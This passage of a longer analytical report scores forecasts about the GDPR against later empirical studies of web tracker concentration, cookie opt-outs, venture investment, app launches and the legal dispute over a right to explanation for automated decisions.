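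This forecast has a direction and a mechanism but no size or date. It is also about who enters a market, which is harder to observe than market shares because there is no record of the websites that people decided not to start.

Lobbyists soon used the argument. Project DISCO, a blog run by a trade association for technology companies, applied the model to the EU's proposed consent rules. It also repeated the three economists' second argument, that people might stay with a company they had already given consent to even when a newcomer was better. Large technology companies had their own reasons to oppose strict consent rules, and saying that the rules would help large companies was a more appealing objection than saying that the rules would hurt their own business.

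### Two forecasts that large companies would lose

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to data portability, which lets them get the data they have provided to a company in a common machine-readable format and take it elsewhere. Oliver Wyman, the consultancy that forecast £5 billion a year in fines, expected firms to use this right to "poach" data. A small retailer could make a shopper personal offers from the first day if the shopper could bring years of purchase records from a large one.

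This forecast was weaker than it looked, because large companies can use the right to data portability too. A large retailer can invite a small shop's customers to bring their data with them, and it has more money to spend on persuading them. Whether portability weakens large companies therefore depends on whether they or their smaller competitors make better use of it.

Targeted advertising relies on cookies and similar identifiers, which the GDPR treats as personal data. People who forecast the end of targeted advertising assumed that websites would have to ask before using these identifiers, that most people would refuse, and that advertisers would then stop paying. Some of the British firms behind the Direct Marketing Association's estimate of £47 billion had expected to lose direct marketing altogether.

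Online advertising would have survived even if everyone had refused consent, because advertisements can still be sold without a cookie identifier. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites research showing that their price falls by about half, which would be a severe loss for a newspaper.

### Websites kept Google and dropped others

Johnson and colleagues also ran one of the main tests of whether large companies gained. They studied the outside suppliers that websites use for things such as advertising, visitor statistics, videos and social media buttons. When somebody opens a page, their browser contacts each supplier, so software can list them. The researchers scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a connection that made their visits appear to come from France.

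The average site used 14.5 suppliers just before the law took effect and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15%. Three quarters of that fall happened within a few days of 25 May. Market concentration rose by 17% over the same week. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many tiny firms.

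A market can become more concentrated even though its leader loses business. Take an invented market with 100 contracts, of which the leader has 40 and six smaller firms have 10 each. Customers then cancel 10% of their contracts with the leader and 20% of those with everyone else. The leader is left with 36 and the others with 8 each, or 84 in total. The leader has lost four contracts, but its share has risen from 40% to 43%, and concentration has gone from

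40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200

to about 2,380. Had everyone lost the same percentage, it would have stayed at 2,200.

Facebook's figures show the same effect. The share of sites that used Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0% in the first week, while its share of all links between sites and suppliers rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. The share of sites using each of Google's main products fell by around 5 or 6 percentage points, but the company's share of links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google.

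Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration. Without them, concentration would have fallen by 6%. The shift was therefore towards Google and, to a much smaller extent, Facebook, rather than from small suppliers to large ones in general.

Most of this was temporary:

| Type of supplier | Suppliers per site, after one week | Suppliers per site, end of 2018 | Concentration, after one week | Concentration, end of 2018 |
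|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −15% | 0% | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising | −24% | −6% | +25% | +6% |
| Hosting | −10% | +5% | +2% | −1% |
| Audience measurement | −11% | −2% | +6% | 0% |
| Social media | −12% | −3% | +4% | −4% |

People who quote the 17% often leave out the fourth column of figures and the low starting point. Concentration across all suppliers rose from 146 to 171, while American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated above 2,500. The figures are low partly because they treat video players and advertising exchanges as competitors. In audience measurement, where Google Analytics dominates, concentration was already above 4,000 and rose by 239 points in the first week, more than twice the 100-point increase that leads the same regulators to look closely at a merger.

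The law may have had a lasting effect even though the number of suppliers returned to its old level. Websites' use of suppliers had grown by about 6% in the year before May 2018, and at that rate the average site would have had about 15 by December instead of 14.6. By the end of the year, websites had restored only a third of the links they had cut in May, and most of the growth came from suppliers they had not used before. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, because many sites outside Europe also changed how they treated European visitors, and the researchers scanned only once before the deadline. They therefore rightly put more trust in the sudden drop than in later changes.

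Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, reached a similar result with different data. They followed about 110,000 websites and found that suppliers in general lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share grew. Their data show what a visitor from the United States would have encountered, so they measured how far the GDPR's effects spread to people it didn't protect. The agreement between two teams measuring from opposite sides of the Atlantic is reassuring, since both found that Google gained relative to other suppliers.

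### Consent, fear of fines or the platforms' own rules

Google's gain matches the direction of Campbell and colleagues' forecast, but consent was probably not the cause. The scanning software never clicked on anything, so it recorded only the suppliers that a site contacted before a visitor had agreed or refused. Visitors' choices therefore cannot explain the drop.

Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 25 points both on the 14% of sites that used a known tool for consent or cookie notices and on the rest. If websites had dropped obscure suppliers to show visitors a shorter and more familiar list, concentration should have risen mainly on the sites that asked for consent. Few visitors would have seen such a list anyway. In a survey of 1,000 popular European sites that August, none named its suppliers on the first consent screen.

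Fear of fines fits the evidence better. Most of the cuts came within days of the deadline, although companies had had the text for two years. The stronger evidence is that sites with a few European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites whose visitors were nearly all European. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so an American newspaper with 5% of its readers in Europe risked the same percentage of its turnover as a French one, but had much less to lose by removing trackers for Europeans.

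A website afraid of a fine might well keep Google as a supplier, because Google's products earn it more money or because it expects a company with so large a legal staff to comply. It might also hope that regulators would pursue Google first, as they eventually did in this industry. The first GDPR-era penalties over cookies that Johnson and colleagues list came in December 2020, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. The lack of fines before then may also explain why websites began adding suppliers again in the second half of 2018.

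Sites with visitors in countries with strict regulators made slightly smaller cuts at first, which doesn't fit as neatly, though they also restored fewer suppliers later. The measure of strictness came from a 2008 survey, so it may be out of date.

Two later events support the idea that pressure on websites, whatever its source, tends to favour large suppliers. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry introduced a revised system for passing on people's consent choices, and in spring 2021 the French regulator set a deadline for complying with its cookie rules. Johnson and colleagues found that after each event websites used fewer suppliers and concentration rose.

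The third possible cause is that Google and Facebook set terms that favoured themselves. In 2018 neither had joined the industry's consent system, so a website had to pass on visitors' choices to each of them separately. That extra work should have driven websites away, but they stayed. Google had also brought several other advertising companies under its own contracts, which may have made using Google a convenient way to comply. Johnson and colleagues conclude that websites' choices caused the change, and they found almost no sign of suppliers leaving the market. But websites could choose only among the terms on offer, and the researchers could not observe prices or contracts, so the platforms' terms may have played some part.

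On this evidence, the forecast was right about the direction of the effect, at least for a few months, but probably wrong about the mechanism in this market. However, Johnson and colleagues tested links between businesses, whereas Campbell and colleagues had modelled a website asking its own visitors for consent.

### Fewer people to follow, but easier to follow

*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) tested whether people would refuse cookies, using records from a company that works with many of the world's largest travel websites. When somebody searches for a flight or a hotel, the company predicts whether they are about to buy. If it predicts they are not, it shows them advertisements from other travel agencies. The company recognises people by its cookies, so anyone who refuses them disappears from its records.

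Aridor and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare travel sites in major European countries with sites in countries where the GDPR did not apply. The number of cookies observed by the company that supplied the data fell by about 12.5%. So some people did opt out of tracking, but far fewer than the majority that the most pessimistic marketers had imagined.

The remaining people were easier to track. The share of identifiers that the company saw repeatedly over a period rose by 8%, probably because many of those who refused tracking had already been protecting their privacy, for instance by deleting their cookies, so the company had repeatedly counted them as new people.

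A 12.5% fall in cookies may well mean that fewer than 12.5% of people refused them, because someone who deletes cookies after every visit is counted as a new person each time. If ten people each visit a site three times and two of them delete their cookies after every visit, the company sees 14 identifiers. Eight belong to the people who keep their cookies, and the other six appear once and never return. If those two people instead refuse cookies altogether, the company sees only the eight returning identifiers. Its records shrink by 43%, although only 20% of the people refused.

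Clicks on the company's advertisements fell at once, and revenue fell with them. Advertisers then bid more for the people who were left, probably because they could now see more clearly which advertisements led to a purchase. The final estimate for revenue was still negative, but Aridor and colleagues could not distinguish it statistically from zero. The company's predictions about who would buy did not get significantly worse.

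This result is uncomfortable for people who care about privacy, since those who refused tracking made everyone else easier to track. It also clearly contradicts the forecast that advertising would collapse, although the evidence comes from one company in one industry. That company's advertisements also depended on what people were searching for at that moment, so a business that builds profiles from months of browsing might have suffered more.

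### Lost visitors or lost records

*Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) covered many more companies, using data on 1,084 firms from Adobe's website statistics service. It compared the change in European visits after 25 May 2018 with the change in the same weeks of 2017. Recorded page views fell by 11.7%. Among the firms that sold goods online, recorded revenue fell by 13.3%.

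A fall in recorded visits may not be a fall in actual visits. If a firm's statistics show 100 visits one week and 88 the next, the firm may have lost business because 12 people stayed away. Or 12 people may have visited as usual but refused to let Adobe count them, a choice the law was meant to give them.

Goldberg and colleagues compared page views by how people had reached each site. Views from people who had typed the address or used a bookmark fell by about 9%, compared with about 26% for those who had clicked on a display advertisement. People who type an address or use a bookmark are not responding to marketing, so the fall in their page views suggests lost records. The larger fall among people who clicked on advertisements is consistent with the GDPR also making those advertisements less effective.

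In *Balancing act*, a policy brief for Stanford's SIEPR, Goldberg estimated that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users refused to let the firms record their data, and that actual revenue fell by at least 0.4%. That minimum is about $360 a week for the average firm, whose recorded revenue fell by about $9,000 a week. As much as 96% of the recorded fall could therefore come from unrecorded data rather than lost revenue. But if only 0.6% of users refused, nearly all of the fall was real.

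These figures don't show how much of the 12% drop came from lost sales and how much from sales that went unrecorded. The travel company's loss of 12.5% of its cookies makes a large loss of records plausible, but websites asked for consent in different ways, so its figure may not apply to others. Claiming that the GDPR cost websites 12% of their revenue means counting every unrecorded sale as lost.

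The total is less certain than it looks, too, especially for revenue:

| Method | Recorded page views | Recorded revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the same firms in 2017 | −11.7% | −13.3% |
| The same, leaving out four weeks on either side of the deadline | −16.0% | −16.1% |
| Comparison with North American visitors in 2018 | −8.1% | −5.6% |
| Comparison with a weighted mix of firms' 2017 figures | −8.7% | −1.4% |

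The third row probably understates the effect, because some firms applied their new privacy rules to North Americans as well. The last row is harder to discount. For that row, Goldberg and colleagues chose the mix that best matched the 2018 figures before the law took effect, then checked whether the two diverged afterwards, and found that revenue hardly did. When they repeated this with randomly chosen firms that the law had not yet affected, 22% of the trials gave a result at least as striking.

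Evidence from these firms does partly support Campbell and colleagues' mechanism. In an interview published as the Marketing Science Institute's *How the GDPR Impacted Firms' Online Visibility and Revenues* (2021), Goldberg said that larger sites, particularly larger online shops, had suffered less, and that smaller firms seemed to find it harder to get consent. The need for consent may therefore have helped large websites compete with small ones, even though it did little to help Google compete with other suppliers. Only evidence on market entry, like that from studies of apps and venture funding, could show that it kept new websites from starting.

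### Why few large companies lost data to competitors

The forecast about portability has been the least accurate of the three. There is little evidence that enough people have moved their data to affect a large platform, and the text of the GDPR gives several reasons why they wouldn't.

Article 20 covers data that a person has "provided", and only when the company uses it on the basis of consent or a contract. It doesn't cover conclusions the company has drawn about that person, which may be worth more to an advertiser than the original data. A company must send the data directly to another company only where this is "technically feasible", and the law doesn't require either company to build a system that makes it feasible. Even a perfect transfer wouldn't help much with a social network, because the person's friends would still be on the old site.

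Getting the data can also be hard, as in the long dispute over what Meta's download tools leave out.

The EU seems to have concluded that the Article 20 right to move data was too weak. Its Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest platforms, requires them to provide free tools for moving data and continuous, real-time access to it, including data that people generate by using a service. If Article 20 had let small firms poach customers as easily as Oliver Wyman expected, there would have been little need for these rules. The new duties apply only to the largest platforms, which avoids a problem the original forecast overlooked, that large companies could use Article 20 against small ones.

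### What later studies add

Reviews of the research mostly support the forecast that the GDPR would help large companies. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) examined 31 studies and found modest gains in privacy, higher market concentration, and compliance costs that fell disproportionately on smaller firms. But the number of studies can make the evidence look more independent than it is, because several of the best-known ones examine the same few months of 2018. Two of these, by Johnson and Goldberg, share the same three authors.

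The GDPR's effects in later years are also hard to isolate, because by 2021 Apple and Google were restricting the identifiers that advertisers use to follow people on phones. If a small advertising company lost business in 2022, the cause might have been the GDPR, Apple's rules or both. In the same interview, Johnson called such restrictions "seismic" and expected marketers to start targeting groups of similar people instead of individuals. Part of his forecast depended on browsers removing the cookies that follow people between sites, but Google dropped its plan to remove them from Chrome in 2024.

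Targeted advertising has not ended. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours free markets, found in 2025 that privacy laws had not fundamentally changed how online companies make money. A more recent study of web tracking, reported in Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, found that advertising accounts for about two thirds of the tracking connections on websites. The same few tracker owners, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Adobe, topped the rankings in every country studied. These large companies have kept their position, but they were also at the top before 2018, so the rankings are weak evidence of whether the GDPR helped them stay there.

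The law also created business for companies that help websites comply. Very few sites used such suppliers in May 2018, but the number more than doubled by the end of the year, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 57%. The established leader, TrustArc, didn't benefit. In the few cases where a website had used both TrustArc and a competitor and then dropped one, it always dropped TrustArc. OneTrust, a competitor, now appears on a large share of the sites in the tracking study.

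## Forecasts about start-ups, apps and new products

Forecasts about innovation are harder to check than those about advertising and web traffic, because they concerned companies and products that did not exist yet in May 2018. The studies of advertising and web traffic followed companies that already did. Pessimists expected the GDPR to reduce the number of new firms, while optimists expected it to increase trust in online services and create a market for products that protect privacy.

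### What forecasters expected

Cave, Schindler and colleagues (2012) made both kinds of forecast in *Data Protection Review*, an assessment of the Commission's draft for the European Parliament's industry committee. The researchers, from RAND Europe and the Dutch research organisation TNO, drew on published research, expert interviews and an online survey.

They expected consent requirements to burden small firms more than large ones, because large firms can easily ask their existing customers. They also expected the record-keeping rules to create duplicate paperwork for small firms, and limits on profiling to undercut existing business models. They wrote in their table of impacts that the profiling article "rules out" freemium cloud services, which offer a free basic version and charge for extras. This forecast was wrong, since such services are still common.

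Cave and colleagues reached their hopeful forecast by a longer chain of reasoning. Foreign customers might not demand privacy simply because no company offered it. If so, European firms that had already paid to meet strict rules at home could sell privacy abroad and gain from being first. But Cave and colleagues attached their most hopeful conclusions to an amended version of the law, with lighter record-keeping, a narrower article on profiling and no special limits on "massive or frequent" transfers of data abroad. That version never took effect. The final law still requires both companies and the contractors that handle their data to keep records, and it doesn't let a company justify repeated transfers abroad by its own legitimate interests.

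None of Cave and colleagues' 18 conclusions includes a number. They thought the available economic data were too incomplete and short-term to capture the full costs and benefits of privacy rules.

The Commission did not quantify its forecast about trust either. The GDPR's preamble states that trust will allow the digital economy to develop. This implies that people who feel protected will use more online services and that companies will then compete to protect them.

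Critics later remembered their own side's forecasts as accurate. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), a note from an American technology think tank, said that harm to European technology firms had been "widely predicted" and that a new study had confirmed it. The note came out six months after the law took effect, so it is evidence only of what critics remembered. Among the earlier forecasts, Christensen and Etro's simulation did give a figure, a 3 to 5% fall in the number of firms in the worst-hit sector.

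### Venture investment in Europe and the United States

The study that ITIF cited was about venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare deals in the EU and the US between July 2017 and September 2018. After the law took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell 17.6% relative to the US, and the average amount raised per deal fell 39.6%.

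ITIF reported this as a fall of more than 50% in the capital invested, probably by combining the two figures:

(1 − 0.176) × (1 − 0.396) ≈ 0.50

Jia and colleagues directly estimated the percentage fall in total investment at 26.5%. Both figures are relative to the US, so they don't mean that European investment fell by that much. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* reports that total investment in EU ventures was flat from 2017 to 2018, while it grew by 50% elsewhere.

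The three economists then extended their data back to 2014 and forward to April 2019, and other versions of the work split the deals by where the investors were:

| Study | Deals | Change in the number of EU deals relative to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues (2018) | All | −17.6% |
| Published version (2021) | All | −26.1% |
| Summary of follow-up work (2021) | With investors from outside the EU | −22.2% |
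| | With investors from another EU country | −15.8% |
| | With investors from the venture's own country | −12.1% |
| Follow-up paper (2025) | Led by American investors | −20.6% |
| | By EU investors | −13.0%, not statistically significant |

The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the paper's publisher. It was also larger for the firms that pessimists had worried about. Deals fell by 30.3% for ventures up to three years old and by about 31% for those that relied more on data. The fall began after the law's adoption in 2016 for ventures selling to consumers, but only in May 2018 for those selling to businesses. Overall, the effects were much smaller before May 2018 than afterwards, according to the abstract of the published version, *The Short-Run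 Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021).

American start-ups may be a poor comparison group, because if investors moved their money from Europe to the US, the same money counts once as a European loss and again as an American gain. Jia and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) reported a similar fall when comparing the EU with countries such as Canada, Israel, India and Japan instead. That supports the original finding but doesn't rule out double counting, because investors can also move money from Europe to Israel.

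The objection matters more now that the follow-up work has found the clearest effect among foreign investors. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) could not distinguish the fall in EU investors' deals from chance. It also found that deals combining European and American investors became about 37% more likely, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. An American investor who didn't know how a German regulator would treat a start-up's data may have preferred to leave that judgement to a German investor. So some of the missing American-led deals probably still happened, but with a European leading them.

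A revision of that paper by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) uses a better design, a triple difference. It compares industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, in both places. Suppose that deals in data-heavy industries fall by 30% in Europe and rise by 2% in the US, while deals in other industries fall by 12% in Europe and don't change in the US. The estimated effect, in percentage points, is

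(−30 − (−12)) − (2 − 0) = −20

This design cancels out any European slump or American boom that affected all industries equally. Jin and colleagues used it and found a relative fall of 19.2% in European funding rounds that had American investors but no European ones. This makes it more likely that the GDPR put off American investors. It is only weak evidence about total funding, because European investors may have replaced some of the Americans.

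Investors might also have postponed deals until they understood the law. If they had then caught up, the number of deals would have risen above normal for a time. Instead, some of the shortfall continued, so at least part of the investment was lost or delayed for longer. The data in all these papers end by 2019, and the pandemic made any later recovery hard to detect. Wagman told AdExchanger that the pace of investment in the EU halved in late 2019 and 2020, and that it did not recover as it did in the US.

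The number of deals is also only a rough measure of innovation. Jia and colleagues pointed out that society might be better off if some harmful firms never got funded.

### A third of the apps in Google's store

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported a much larger effect on apps. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. The store had 2.8 million apps available at the end of 2017 and about 32% fewer a year later.

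They also found that developers launched 47.2% fewer new apps. Launches were harder to count than departures because their software often took months to discover a new app, and an app launched in 2019 had less time to be discovered than one launched in 2017. To keep this from making recent launches look rarer than they were, they compared only apps discovered within the same number of quarters after launch.

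The same month, the Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) objected in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google had removed many of the apps itself. They reported that the store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018 alone and another half a million by the end of April. The total then held steady until 19 May, after which it fell by a further 750,000. By these figures, about 45% of the decline came before the week the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues had expected existing apps to leave only when the law took effect, and their quarterly data could not distinguish exits in April from those in June.

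Developers acting independently are unlikely to withdraw more than 100,000 apps on the same day, so that drop looks like a mass removal by Google. Kollnig and Binns suggested several reasons for such a removal. Google had better software for detecting copied and low-quality apps, it was removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, and it had announced a minimum technical standard that would exclude outdated apps. The technical standard is a weak explanation for removals in the spring of 2018, because it applied only from the second half of that year.

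Janßen and colleagues had argued that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the departures. They also noted that 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. But we would expect the same pattern if Google was removing apps with poor privacy practices. The departing apps had also received few updates, but a clean-up of neglected apps would have produced that too.

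Apps left at similar rates inside and outside the EU, which also fits a worldwide clean-up. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left, while the averages for six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues took this to mean that the GDPR had affected developers everywhere. That is possible, but less than 18% of the store's revenue came from Europe, and a Japanese developer with few European users had little reason to withdraw an app worldwide.

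The GDPR clearly caused some of the app removals. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. The survey did not reach developers who had given up entirely. Google may also have tightened its privacy checks partly because of the GDPR, which would make some of its removals an indirect effect of the law. Still, attributing the loss of a third of the store's apps entirely to the GDPR very likely overstates the law's effect. In its 2025 review of the research, the French regulator CNIL also attributed the result to Google's actions, though it has an interest in doing so.

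The fall in launches is harder to attribute to something other than the GDPR. Kollnig and Binns considered Apple's store a natural comparison group and noted that its total number of apps did not drop sharply in 2018. But launches there fell by about half, as they did in Google's store, and Google's policies can't explain the fall in Apple's. One in eleven of the German developers also said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

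The main reason to doubt this result is that launches were already falling in both stores as the deadline approached. Developers may have been planning ahead for the law, or a boom in apps may have been ending anyway. Launches in Google's store fell from around 200,000 a quarter before the GDPR to about 60,000 by 2020. Without a comparison group of developers that the law didn't affect, nobody can say how much of that decline the law caused.

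### The value of apps that nobody made

A drop in the number of apps matters to users only if some of the missing apps would have been good. Janßen and colleagues first asked whether developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed. If they can, a costly law mostly stops apps that few people would have used. If they can't, the missing apps would have been as good on average as the ones developers launched.

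The paper tested this by comparing the fall in launches with the fall in use of the new apps, measured by the number of ratings an app received relative to the number of Android users. Launches fell by 47.2% and use by 45.3%. Because the two falls were almost equal, success looked close to unpredictable.

They then estimated how easily people could replace a missing app with another one. Their model expresses this as a number, σ, between 0 and 1. At 1, apps are perfect substitutes and losing half of them costs users nothing. They estimated σ at 0.36. Finally, they took the apps available in the second quarter of 2017, removed 47.2% at random and calculated how much value users lost. A simplified version of their formula gives nearly the same answer:

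share of value left ≈ (share of apps left)^(1 − σ) = 0.528^0.64 ≈ 0.66

The full calculation gives a loss of 32%. That figure is itself a forecast, because it applies to a distant future in which all pre-GDPR apps have disappeared and launches have stayed low.

The forecast is very sensitive to the assumption that developers cannot predict an app's success. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, somewhat less than the number of launches, which suggests that developers had a little foresight. When Janßen and colleagues allowed for a correlation of just 0.12 between an app's expected and actual quality, the estimated loss fell from 32% to 17.5%.

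Google's changes could also affect this calculation. Kollnig and Binns noted that in 2018 Google changed its search results to favour better apps, and that some developers' downloads dropped suddenly. If the new system also favoured established apps, new ones would have got less use even if their quality had not changed. Many apps in the store were also near-copies of popular ones, and users lose little when a copy is missing, even if many people would have installed it.

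Janßen and colleagues put the loss at $28.74 a year for each Android user worldwide, compared with a gain in privacy worth between $1.13 and $11.25. They had little confidence in the dollar value of the loss because they found no reliable way to isolate how an app's price affects demand for it. Using the smaller loss of 17.5%, the dollar value would be about $16.

### Privacy products and trust

Optimists were right that privacy would attract investors. After the law's announcement, European start-ups in privacy and data security received 50% more investments per month, a bigger rise than in the US, according to AdExchanger. These start-ups were too few to make up for the fall in investment elsewhere. CNIL cites research by Frey and Presidente that found an increase in patents on technology related to the GDPR.

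It is less clear that European firms gained the advantage Cave and colleagues had hoped for. OneTrust and TrustArc, for example, are both American. They had to learn the GDPR's rules too, but they could sell to European companies from the first day.

Innovation may also have moved from start-ups to established firms. Jia and colleagues describe a 2015 model by Krasteva and two co-authors in which higher compliance costs for small firms lead to more innovation inside established ones. That prediction fits research by Blind, Niebel and colleagues, which, according to CNIL, found a more positive effect on established firms and firms that sell to other businesses. Such a move would appear as a loss in a study of start-ups, even if the new product still reached the market.

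Ordinary products became only slightly more private. About 50% of apps launched before the GDPR asked for at least one sensitive permission, compared with 44% of those launched afterwards, and part of that fall continued an earlier trend. In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found limited change in how many contained tracking by outside companies. The change would probably have been larger if customers had started to demand privacy.

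The evidence on how the GDPR affected trust is weak. CNIL cites a study of Dutch online shops as an example of compliance increasing consumers' trust, and another study in which people became more selective and more active in deciding what to share. Both results give the optimists some support, but neither shows that trust made people buy more. Janßen and colleagues found no sign that people preferred apps that asked for fewer permissions, but this is weak evidence too, because many users never look at the permissions. In 2025, CNIL was still asking researchers how to measure the GDPR's effect on trust.

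### The direction and the size

Pessimists were right about the direction of the GDPR's effect on American venture investment in Europe, and probably on new apps. Cave and colleagues expected small firms to suffer more, which fits the larger fall in deals for young ventures. The Commission's forecast about trust can't be scored, because the Commission didn't say what would rise, by how much or when.

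Christensen and Etro forecast a 3 to 5% fall in the number of firms in business, whereas the 26% and 47% falls were in deals and app launches. The number of firms changes slowly because most firms in any year started in earlier years. If a tenth of the firms in a market are new each year and entry falls by a quarter, there will be only 2.5% fewer firms after one year. A large fall in new deals is therefore compatible with a small early fall in the number of firms, so the studies of deals and apps can't show whether the forecast was too low.

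The researchers who measured the fall in investment did not foresee its size either. Wagman had studied a 1999 American financial privacy law and told AdExchanger that he had expected the GDPR to reduce investment too, "but not for the effect to be so substantial".

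## Forecasts that the GDPR would block machine learning in Europe

Forecasters also expected the GDPR to hold back machine learning, in which software learns from examples how to make predictions. In June 2016, two months after Parliament approved the law, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) warned that it might force companies to overhaul standard techniques completely. The two Oxford researchers thought the law would create a "right to explanation", letting people ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision about them. They welcomed this because it would give computer scientists a reason to design fairer and more intelligible systems.

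### What Article 22 restricts

Their forecast started from Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them if it is based "solely" on automated processing. Article 22 applies if a bank's software turns down a loan and nobody at the bank looks at the application, but not if an employee seriously considers the application and treats the software's output as one piece of evidence.

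A company can still fully automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data.

Goodman and Flaxman thought Article 22 might prohibit many of the algorithms then used for credit, insurance, advertising, recommendations and social networks. This was doubtful for many of those uses, because the article covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which a film recommendation rarely has.

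They also saw a dilemma in the rules on sensitive data. If the rules covered only data that directly stated someone's ethnicity, they would achieve little, because a lender could get much the same result from postcodes. If they covered everything correlated with ethnicity, the lender might have to delete so much data that its predictions became useless.

Goodman and Flaxman thought that satisfying the right to explanation would at least mean showing how a model's inputs relate to its prediction, for instance which facts about an applicant counted most. This is easy for a simple formula but very hard for a neural network, whose output depends on a huge number of learned weights. A company that had to explain every decision might therefore have to give up its most accurate models.

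### The dispute about a right to explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the law contained no such right. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision. A credit agency can tell everyone that it considers income and missed payments, but it has to score a particular applicant before it can tell her that she was refused a loan because of two missed payments.

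Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR required only a general explanation of how a system works. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in the preamble, which isn't binding. An earlier draft had included that right, so the negotiators seemed to have dropped it on purpose. Wachter and colleagues worried that the rules on automated decisions would be "toothless", which is nearly the opposite of forcing an overhaul of machine learning.

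Selbst and Powles (2017) took a middle position in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They agreed that no single provision was called a "right to explanation", but argued that the right was real because Articles 13 to 15 required the information provided to be meaningful.

The technical problem also turned out to be easier than Goodman and Flaxman had feared. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people what change would have led to a different decision. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned €3,000 more. The lender can find that figure by rerunning the model with different incomes until the decision changes. It doesn't have to interpret the model's weights, so it can keep using a neural network.

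### What the Court of Justice decided

The EU's Court of Justice did not settle the argument until December 2023, when it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, a point on which Wachter and colleagues had found the text ambiguous.

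The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court ruled that Article 15 entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Sending a complicated formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed a similar kind of explanation. If a company says the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

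Goodman and Flaxman predicted the law more accurately than their critics did, though it took nearly nine years to find out. Their forecast about industry was much less accurate. The Court accepted a form of explanation that works with complex models, so lenders did not have to abandon them. Because both rulings came late, they can't explain much about the state of European AI before 2024.

### Data, decisions and costs

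The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, made the broadest forecast. Its 2018 report predicted that the GDPR would put European companies at a disadvantage in AI against North American and Asian ones. A year later, according to ITIF's summary, the center's analysts Castro and Chivot argued that the law would do this by limiting the collection and use of data, restricting automated decisions, and raising compliance costs and risks. They said Europe would "fall behind" the United States and China unless the EU reformed the law.

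That forecast has Europe falling further behind through three mechanisms, but it gives no date or measure. It also includes no estimate of how far behind Europe already was in 2019, so nobody can calculate how much further it has fallen because of the law.

Of the mechanisms the forecasts described, the limit on data has mattered most, and the Center deserves credit for naming it. Castro and Chivot recommended letting companies reuse data for new purposes where the risk was minimal. But the public argument was mostly about automated decisions. Goodman and Flaxman expressly assumed that a company had obtained its data legitimately. That was a natural assumption in 2016, when a typical example was a bank learning from its own customers' records, but it does not suit a chatbot whose developer has copied a large part of the web.

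### Why training data became the main conflict

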